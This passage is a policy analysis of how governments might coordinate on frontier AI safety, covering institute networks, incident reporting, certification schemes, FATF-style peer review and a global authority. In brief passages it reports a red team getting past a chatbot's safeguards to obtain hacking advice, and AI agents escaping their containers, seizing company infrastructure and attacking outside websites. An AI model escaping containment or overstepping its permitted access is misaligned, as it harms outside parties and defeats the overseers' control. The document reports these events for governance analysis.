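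The language work relied more on having several countries involved, because reviewers knew local law and customs as well as the language. But it did not strictly require institutes from several countries. The network tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute, and one rich institute could hire reviewers from many countries. Cooperation probably made that expertise cheaper and easier to find.

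Some of the most useful products began at a single institute and were later reused by others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect. Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, ran the main language tests. The third joint test used CAISI's version of a set of hacking tasks, even though the United States did not take part.

Such reuse can be superadditive because it helps weak institutes most, though it also spreads any flaw in a tool. The network is only partly responsible for this reuse, because anyone can download Inspect for free and members might have adopted it anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with less help.

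There seems to be no public record of a developer changing a model because of the joint tests. Vij and colleagues offered developers lessons, such as testing safeguards in every language a model officially supports. But they did not say which results came from Mistral Large and which from Gemma 2, so outsiders could not connect a later improvement in either model to a particular finding. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were also already public, so no decision to release them depended on the results.

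The British institute's own testing has had a clearer effect than the joint work. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that simulates attacks, says that companies try to fix the flaws the team finds and then report back. The team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The joint work may reduce risk less directly, by helping a newer institute find a flaw that the British one missed, but nobody has yet documented such a case.

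## Ways to coordinate a network without a world regulator

The national institutes share tools and methods, but a country faces no penalty for ignoring their findings. Governments can strengthen coordination without giving an international body power over companies. From roughly weakest to strongest, they can share incident reports, agree on common tests, accept one another's approvals, review one another's laws against a minimum standard, and restrict trade with countries that fall short of it. Sharing information mostly helps governments that already want to act, while peer review and trade restrictions can also pressure those that do not.

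### Shared incident reports

A shared reporting system can reveal patterns that no country would notice alone. Suppose a new kind of failure causes two incidents a year, each equally likely to happen in any of ten countries, and investigators recognise the pattern only if they see both. Any given country has a 1% chance of seeing both, so with ten separate systems there is a 10% chance that one of them finds the pattern. If all ten countries pool their reports, they always find it. The chance of finding the pattern grows with the square of the share of countries that pool their reports, so five countries pooling theirs would find it 25% of the time.

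Coverage depends on which countries take part. If 60% of incidents happen in the United States, it alone sees both incidents 36% of the time, while the nine other countries together see both 16% of the time.

The reports also have to be comparable. A common form with fields for the supplier and the root cause would have shown much sooner that Irregular's faulty test environment had affected four developers.

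### Common tests and mutual recognition

Common tests make results comparable, as the institutes' joint exercises did. Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's approval of a product instead of testing it again. In aviation, for example, China accepts another country's aircraft certificates and crew licences if that country's requirements meet the minimum set by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

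Mutual recognition of test results frees testers for other work but removes second opinions. Suppose five institutes have ten models to test, and each institute can test either all ten briefly or two thoroughly. A brief test catches a dangerous model 20% of the time, and a thorough test 60% of the time. If every institute tests every model briefly and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches a given dangerous model is 67%. If they divide the models and accept one another's results, the chance is 60%.

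But if half of each institute's misses have a cause common to all five, the brief tests together catch only 52%, and dividing the work is better. Institutes that use the same software and methods can therefore gain from recognising one another's results, while those with really different methods should keep testing the same models.

A country that recognises foreign approvals also needs to be able to stop recognising them. In 2015 Britain halted flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Britain did not need ICAO's permission, and other countries could take its decision into account when making their own.

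For frontier AI, an American approval would be the most useful one to recognise, since most leading developers are in the United States. Other governments cannot sensibly rely on it yet because the US government has not published the framework it uses.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues also developed jurisdictional certification, the most detailed plan for combining minimum standards with trade restrictions. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would need to have adopted agreed minimum rules for civilian AI and be able to enforce them.

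To qualify, a country might have to license the training and release of models above a certain computing threshold, the companies that train them, and the operation of large data centres. Companies would have to give their national regulator information about a model before training it. Data centres would report customers who were training frontier models.

National regulators would inspect companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign officials. A country that couldn't afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, though the country would still have to punish violations itself.

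Certified countries could refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues point out that governments normally have to decide to punish a violator, whereas under these laws they would punish by default and would have to act together to avoid it.

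The same design could make the scheme fragile. Suppose five countries have AI markets worth 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units, and each stays certified only while the other members' markets add up to at least 48. If one of the smallest countries leaves, everyone else stays. If the largest leaves, the countries with markets of 25 and 15 follow, because the other members' markets now total only 35 for the first and 45 for the second. The last two countries then leave as well, because each has only the other's market of 10. Trager and colleagues warn of this kind of cascade, which the loss of a few key markets could start.

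Aviation is the best evidence offered that international audits and national bans can reinforce each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ban anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country does not meet ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. The threat of a ban gives countries a reason to act on the audits, which in turn help keep a ban from looking like protectionism.

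Trager and colleagues describe the resulting safety as greater than the sum of its parts, and almost exactly the same would have to be true of national AI institutions. They base this description on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, so it is an informed opinion, not a measurement. They also cite research on treaties in general, which found that agreements tied to trade are much more likely to have their intended effects.

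### A standards body created at a summit

Three years later, Trager (2026) proposed a faster version in *Foreign Affairs*. Leaders or ministers would create a standards body by joint declaration, without a treaty, and it could be working within months. Its standards might forbid developing models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

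The body would read each country's laws and orders to see whether they met the standards, rather than inspect companies, and then publish lists of countries that passed and failed. Nobody would have to visit California, for example, to find out whether the US government requires companies to report incidents. Members could refuse to supply the countries that failed, and several members make things that chip production depends on. Trager mentions lithography machines from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory from South Korea and materials from Japan and Taiwan.

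Reading laws is much easier than finding out whether anyone obeys them. To check compliance, Trager proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power to developers and having leading developers share information directly. These measures could expose a large unlicensed training run in a commercial data centre, but probably not one in a secret government facility.

Under the proposal, the United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. That would make it easier for them to join, but either could then block a standard aimed at its own developers. SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, has instead suggested giving governments twice as many votes in total as companies and other non-state members. Each government would have at least one vote, with the number depending on how many leading AI companies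 it hosts. The host states would be powerful, though a large enough group of other members might outvote them.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Both of Trager's plans borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. Like banks, these companies compete across borders and share risks that none can contain alone.

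The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and it still has no treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, known as the 40 Recommendations. As RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains, officials from other countries periodically assess each jurisdiction in a "mutual evaluation". They judge its laws and 11 practical outcomes, such as whether its investigations lead to convictions.

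A country that does badly may go on the grey list, and FATF then monitors it more closely until it fixes agreed problems. The black list is for the most serious cases, and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some of the countries on it. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), while Iran stayed on the black list.

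Banks do much of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make dollar payments. Trager explains that banks often respond by leaving blacklisted countries altogether, and that greylisted countries face higher costs and less investment.

Greylisting may be very costly. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that greylisting reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Greylisted countries often have other problems that deter investors, and the economists may not have fully controlled for these, although they used machine learning to select control variables. An earlier study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general effect of listing on cross-border bank lending.

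Greylisting also changes laws, but its effect on crime is much less clear. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. About half had adequate rules for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9% were effective at it in practice. Separately, FATF found that fewer than 30% of reporting jurisdictions covered terrorist financing through social media and streaming platforms in their national risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

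The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the ownership rules by posing as customers and asking more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up untraceable companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

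This is strong evidence of box-ticking. It also suggests that an AI standards body using a similar list would have the least influence over the countries whose compliance matters most. FATF's pressure works on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. The United States has never been on the grey list, even though FATF assessors gave it the lowest possible rating on company ownership in 2016. Congress later passed a law to close the gap, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

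### Why banks cooperate, and whether AI companies would

Companies that supply computing power are the closest equivalent to banks, because they can see unusual activity by their customers and cut a customer off. If every member country required them to report violations, no company would lose business to a less scrupulous competitor by reporting.

But cloud companies have weaker reasons to obey than banks do. A bank loses little profit when it drops a suspicious customer, while a cloud company that drops a frontier developer may lose one of its largest customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell computing power, and each has also invested in a leading developer or is one itself. AI also has no single service comparable to dollar payments, which almost every international bank needs and one government can withhold.

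Governments could create a similar incentive by fining companies or making them liable for harm. This would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth 100 units and a model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only 1 unit. Governments could avoid this problem by imposing heavy fines when a company breaks safety rules, before any harm occurs, because the company could still pay them.

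Imitating the banks too closely would also do harm. If cloud companies left every greylisted country, hospitals and researchers there would lose access to AI, and a poor country might fail an evaluation mainly because it had too few trained officials. An AI body could reduce this danger by offering help before it listed a country, as ICAO does. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four other countries trained officials there.

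### What governments have begun

On 21 September 2026, in an effort led by Norway and Finland, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds for intervention (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

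The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Only five of the ten members of the institutes' network took part: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

In *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026), Chatham House describes the joint statement as just a call to action, but sees a possible sign that middle powers (here, states other than the United States and China) are building the tools and networks they need to coordinate. This is more hopeful than the institute's view elsewhere that international cooperation on AI is nearly impossible under present conditions. Chatham House wants Britain to lead this coordination and notes that AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The British government is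 also considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents.

Britain, France and Japan did join a second initiative, in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

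The promises in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) vary in strength. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. On incident reports, the signatories only recognise the value of better arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration has no penalties and no procedure for checking whether anyone has kept a promise.

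Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed a stronger approach, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr hope the middle powers will agree on an agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

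Conditional market access is a threshold task. Suppose a developer earns 5 units in each of six countries, and meeting their safety requirements would cost it 12. If one or two countries impose the requirements, the developer will leave those markets, because it loses at most 10. If three do, it will comply, because leaving would lose it 15. No country achieves anything alone, so the combined effect is superadditive. The other three countries aren't needed to make the developer comply, but if they join, the coalition stays effective when a member drops out.

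The coalition would also have to accept some losses. If a developer withheld a model, as Meta did in the EU, people and companies in member countries would go without it while their competitors elsewhere used it.

### A host state that refuses

The US government's position makes refusal a real possibility. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* reports that Trump rejected global rules at a later summit in Shenzhen but then said he was open to common safeguards with China.

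The tools differ in how much they depend on the host state and in how well they work on a model that its developer uses only internally.

| Tool | If the host state refuses | If the model stays inside its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Other countries can pool only the incidents they see | Somebody inside the company must report |
| Common tests | Other countries can test models on sale | Testers need the developer's permission |
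| Mutual recognition | There is no host-state approval to recognise | There is usually no approval to recognise |
| Minimum standards with peer review | Reviewers can publish the gap in the host state's law | Standards can require the host state to regulate training and internal use |
| Market and supply restrictions | Other countries can impose costs, but the host state can retaliate | Restrictions must depend on the host state's law, since there is no product to keep out |

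Market restrictions are the most promising of these when a host state refuses to cooperate, because they act directly on its companies. A developer that earns much of its income abroad may meet foreign requirements even if its own government has none. Some developers might need little pressure, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for treaties on AI safety. A coalition of middle powers could also influence Chinese developers. The US and China are both moving to keep out each other's models (MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*), so companies in both countries will depend more on customers elsewhere.

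The host state can order its companies not to comply, much as the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute. It can also threaten the coalition's members. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A coalition would have to be large enough both to bear its own users' losses and to withstand such pressure.

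Supply restrictions would be even harder to use against the United States. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Cutting off new equipment would not affect chips already installed. The Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines builds their light sources in California, so the United States could stop production of the machines it was being denied. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military protection.

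Many of the countries with this kind of leverage already belong to Pax Silica, a group led by the United States. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Its members have practice coordinating on the goods that a safety coalition might restrict. But they joined to keep trading those goods with each other, and a member that withheld them from the United States over safety would defeat the group's purpose.

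A host state might still accept restraint if it believed its main rival was restrained too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require the two countries to trust each other. Peer review of published laws would not be enough to show that a rival was restrained, because Sacks's objection is about what Chinese laboratories do, whatever Chinese law requires.

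### A model that never goes on sale

Rules that apply when a model goes on sale do not cover models like the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Trager reports that before that attack, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped their containers and together taken over part of the company's infrastructure.

Certifying countries could close part of this gap, because a coalition could make the sale of all of a developer's products depend on how its home government regulates training and internal use. For example, OpenAI could lose foreign income from ChatGPT if the United States had no rules for models that OpenAI kept to itself. Product testing would not create this pressure, since it lets a coalition exclude only the dangerous product, which in this case nobody is selling. This is the strongest argument for certifying countries, but certification would work only if the home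 government cooperated or the coalition could withstand its retaliation.

The 2023 plan also covers only civilian AI. A developer could move a dangerous project into a military programme, where neither the licences nor the reports from data centres would apply. Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer.

Until the host states regulate internal use, other governments depend on what developers choose to do. The Center for American Progress reports that after models at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside websites, both companies paused training and largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards. No foreign government could decide whether the new safeguards were good enough. The promise in the Paris declaration to keep a means of shutting models down applies to this situation. Governments could make it more useful with little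 effort by asking each company that signed to stage a shutdown of an internal model every year in front of an independent observer, and to publish how long it took.

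## The case for a single global authority

A network's tools all leave final decisions to national governments, including the few that host leading developers. Supporters of a single global authority want an international body to take over at least some of those decisions. Their proposals differ widely in how much power the body would have.

### Four designs

| Design | What it could do about a dangerous training run | Closest precedent |
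|---|---|---|
| Forum that recommends | Warn governments | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Inspectorate | Detect the run and report it | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Treaty body that can order a halt | Order the host state or the company to stop | The International Seabed Authority |
| International monopoly | Prevent it by running the only frontier project | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which governments never adopted |

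IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but they cannot close a site. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries each have a veto.

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and its council can suspend an operation in an emergency. Few international bodies have such a power. But governments granted this power over a place none of them owned, whereas a similar body for AI would give orders about companies and data centres inside the world's most powerful countries.

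Under an international monopoly, one organisation would build frontier models and nobody else could. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reports that many scholars and policymakers preferred this solution in the early nuclear era. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was running.

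Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should consider the idea again for AI. They expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than a system of inspections, presumably because inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else was training frontier models, not whether each permitted project was safe. But a monopoly could mean a loss of national sovereignty. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, inspections or a non-proliferation regime, which limits who can have the technology, is the most feasible.

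### The argument step by step

The argument for a strong central body has four steps:

1. Some AI failures cannot be undone.
2. One country outside the rules may be enough to cause such a failure.
3. A network of national institutions cannot cover every country.
4. A central body can.

If all four are true, a network will leave the world exposed to the worst outcomes however well its members work together. Critics have a different objection to each.

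### Failures that nobody can undo

Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a crash, they can ground that model of aircraft, find the fault and change the rules. They could not do this after a lasting loss of human control over AI, so rules against that danger have to work the first time.

The main objection is that experts disagree about how likely such failures are, and the AI incidents of 2026 caused none. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the resulting timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. If governments regulate before they understand a risk, the rules may not fit it, but if they wait, people less willing to accept rules may already have the technology. The researchers think the dilemma is especially acute for AI because both the technology and the uncertainty about it change so quickly.

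Irreversibility therefore justifies strict advance control of a few activities, such as training the most capable models or publishing their weights, but not a world regulator for AI in general. Cihon and colleagues point out that a central body could limit itself to high-risk applications or the computing hardware behind them.

### How many countries the rules must cover

Preventing an irreversible failure depends on the weakest effort among the countries that could cause one. Belfield argues that rules for frontier training can focus on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each of the internationally controlled goods used in nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

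An agreement is therefore much easier to reach early, before more countries become able to train frontier models.

Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep requiring huge numbers of chips, and accepts that the plan would be much less convincing if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites changed this. The United States and China currently have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate in The Korea Times. A binding agreement between them would therefore cover most of the training that worries supporters of a global authority. It would do less to prevent misuse, because once a model's weights are public, people in any country can misuse it.

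### The countries that stay outside

The existing network leaves out China, but a central body would also have to persuade countries to join.

The IAEA has the broad membership an AI authority would want. According to Belfield, 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires most of its members to accept IAEA inspections, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These gaps in the wider nuclear system are especially serious because all four states have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it. The Seabed Authority has a similar gap, because the United States never ratified the treaty behind it. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

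The strictest nuclear inspections also apply mostly to countries without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as these, and they find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. AI may be even harder to inspect than weapons such as missiles, which remain just as useful after inspectors count them. A cyber weapon may stop working once an inspector has seen it.

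One encouraging precedent is a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites for years. But the treaty involved no global authority, only two rivals that each wanted to see what the other was doing. It is better evidence for an agreement between the United States and China than for a world regulator.

### Political power and cost

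Cihon and colleagues use examples from other fields to show that a central body is usually more powerful than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided measures that affect trade because they feared conflicting with World Trade Organization rules.

Separate institutions can work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging manufacturers to replace the chemicals that damaged it with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so worsened climate change. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a remedy, the Kigali Amendment. In AI, one body might promote open weights to give poorer countries access while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

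A central body can also be cheaper than several separate ones. Hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, have their own meetings, staff and reporting duties, and poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to keep up with them all. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same scarce technical experts.

The WTO's later history makes it a less reassuring model, because one powerful member was able to disable the part of the system that made the rules binding. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. After that, a country that lost a case could escape a final ruling by appealing.

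### How long a central body takes

In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce cuts of 38% among 125 parties. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

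Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be slow for two further reasons. A few countries have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more about the technology than most governments do.

Such delays can cancel out the advantage of a stronger body. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is small and the same every year. A network begins work after one year and removes 30% of the risk. A central authority would remove 90%, but takes 11 years to set up, as the Kyoto Protocol did. The authority prevents more harm in total only if the dangerous period lasts more than 16 years. If governments could set it up in three years, that threshold would fall to four years.

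Governments have sometimes been faster. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. But Belfield notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that countries agreed on a model for full inspections only in the early 1970s. A similar AI agency might open quickly but lack real powers for a decade.

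### Capture and brittleness

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A single global body gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts. Critics accused the World Health Organization, for example, of allowing undue corporate influence over its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But Cihon and colleagues also see a danger in having many institutions, because only rich companies and countries can afford to send representatives to every forum. Capture is therefore only a moderate argument against centralisation.

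Brittleness is a more serious problem. A large institution may be unable to adapt when the problem it was created to address changes. In the 1990s, the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rules on participation, and AI changes much faster than labour law. If a prominent global AI body failed publicly, governments might also lose faith in better proposals.

Cihon and colleagues observe that a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This offers less protection if the parts share suppliers, methods and sources of information, as the national AI institutes do. They also think that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation. Governments could make a single authority less brittle by renegotiating its rules at fixed intervals, adding new subjects one at a time, or letting rules expire unless members renew them.

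### Wide membership or strict rules

Countries negotiating an international agreement usually have to choose between more members and stronger commitments. In the case of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with strict obligations, so they chose national pledges with few legal duties, which the president could accept without the Senate. The other countries gave up stronger rules to include the United States, which has since withdrawn twice.

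The argument for a strong global authority depends on every capable country joining and on rules strict enough to stop a dangerous project. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central body could have both, which is probably the most damaging objection to such an authority.

They think a critical-mass approach is more promising, in which a smaller group adopts strict rules first and others join later. Countries can also negotiate parts of a problem separately, so that a major power can accept some parts even if it rejects others. Some scholars think an American-led climate partnership in Asia and the Pacific helped in this way by getting voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

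### Forum shopping

In the dispute over intellectual property in trade, rich countries sought a forum that would favour them. They moved the discussion from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite developing countries' protests.

Moving talks to another forum can also break a deadlock. After talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, outside it. An early example in AI had a less clear result. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

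A central authority would limit forum shopping only if governments stopped using the alternatives, and in 2026 they were creating more. Cihon and colleagues recommended in 2020 that researchers monitor whether AI bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps without central direction. The national institutes have since coordinated by running joint tests. But the White House interrupted British access to American models, and no international body inspects models that companies use only internally.

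### The danger of concentrated power

A body strong enough to stop every dangerous project could do great harm if one government came to dominate it or its managers stopped answering to the member countries. The danger is greatest with an international monopoly, which would own the world's most capable AI and have no rival able to resist it.

Suppose competition between developers carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a monopoly would reduce this to 2%. If a permanent seizure of the monopoly would be as bad as a catastrophe, the monopoly is safer only if the chance of a seizure is below about 8%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of catastrophe or the risk of a seizure.

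Rejecting a monopoly would not remove the danger of concentrated power. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one actor could gain a large enough lead in AI to dominate without anyone's agreement. They see no reason to expect that actor to show the restraint the United States showed when it alone had nuclear weapons. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados in November 2026 that power used to shift between countries but is now moving from governments to a few companies and individuals.

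An inspectorate has much less power to abuse. The main worry is that it would be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold a lot of information about the largest data centres.

### A wrong rule with no exit

A global standard is right or wrong everywhere at once. Suppose anyone who sets a standard has a 10% chance of missing some dangerous ability. With one global standard, the whole world has a 10% chance of missing it. If ten countries set their standards independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 65%, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion.

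A single global standard is much safer if one careless country can cause a catastrophe, but separate national standards are safer if one careful country can notice the problem and warn the others in time. Separate standards also make mistakes easier to find, because regulators can compare results, which they can't do under a single standard.

A country that thinks a global rule is wrong may want to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause. Such an easy exit weakens the protection for everyone, but without an exit, countries could be stuck with a rule too lax to prevent a catastrophe or so strict that it blocks useful medicine and defensive tools.

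Expiry dates help with this, but if the authority's whole mandate ended on a known date, countries would have a reason to prepare for a race. Governments could avoid that by making individual standards expire while keeping the authority and its inspections permanent.

### What leaders asked the UN for

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The joint call led by Norway and Finland that week went furthest towards a global authority. It asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability (President of the Republic of Finland). Such a body would be somewhere between a forum and an inspectorate, and could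 not order a halt.

Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute and campaigns against superintelligence, himself demanded that every country license developers, make them liable for harm and exclude unsafe companies from its market. Even he evidently saw national law as the quickest way to get strict limits.

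On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked countries to take no more than a year to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The summit looked for common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. It was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules.

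Much of the discussion concerned countries with little capacity of their own. According to UN figures cited by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). These measures would help defenders in poorer countries but would not restrain a frontier developer.

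The framework has no agreed text, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to the one-year target. The Paris declaration may have more immediate force. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets.

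### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes any global authority. Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and is home to most of the leading developers, so it can prevent any of the three stronger designs from working.

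China is more supportive in public. On the same day, President Xi Jinping said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But accepting foreign inspectors would be a much larger step, and Chatham House thinks China cannot take it. Through the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai, China can support cooperation without accepting inspections.

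After a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a more limited step: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

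This dialogue is only a forum between two countries, but they are the two whose restraint matters most. It could therefore reduce catastrophic risk more than a framework that a hundred other countries adopted without them. It could also lead to a stronger arrangement if the two countries began by exchanging warnings and test results, and then found ways to verify them.

### National regulators inside a global system

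The IAEA depends on national regulators, although people who call for an "IAEA for AI" can give the impression that it would replace them. National authorities license reactors and keep accounts of nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts. Belfield's plan for AI similarly places an international agency above national regulators.

| Layer | Nuclear energy | Belfield's plan for frontier AI |
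|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Licenses reactors and keeps accounts of nuclear material | Assesses large training runs in advance, audits data centres and may decide on releases |
| International agency | Sets safeguards and checks the accounts | Sets safeguards and monitors compliance |
| Limits on supply | Members do not export nuclear material to countries without safeguards | Members do not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries without safeguards |

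In this plan, a network of national institutes is a step towards an international agency. The institutes first test frontier models, then share data and methods through the network. Governments turn the shared methods into common safeguards at AI summits. The agency later monitors compliance and eventually inspects data centres. Building a good national institute is therefore useful whether or not an agency follows.

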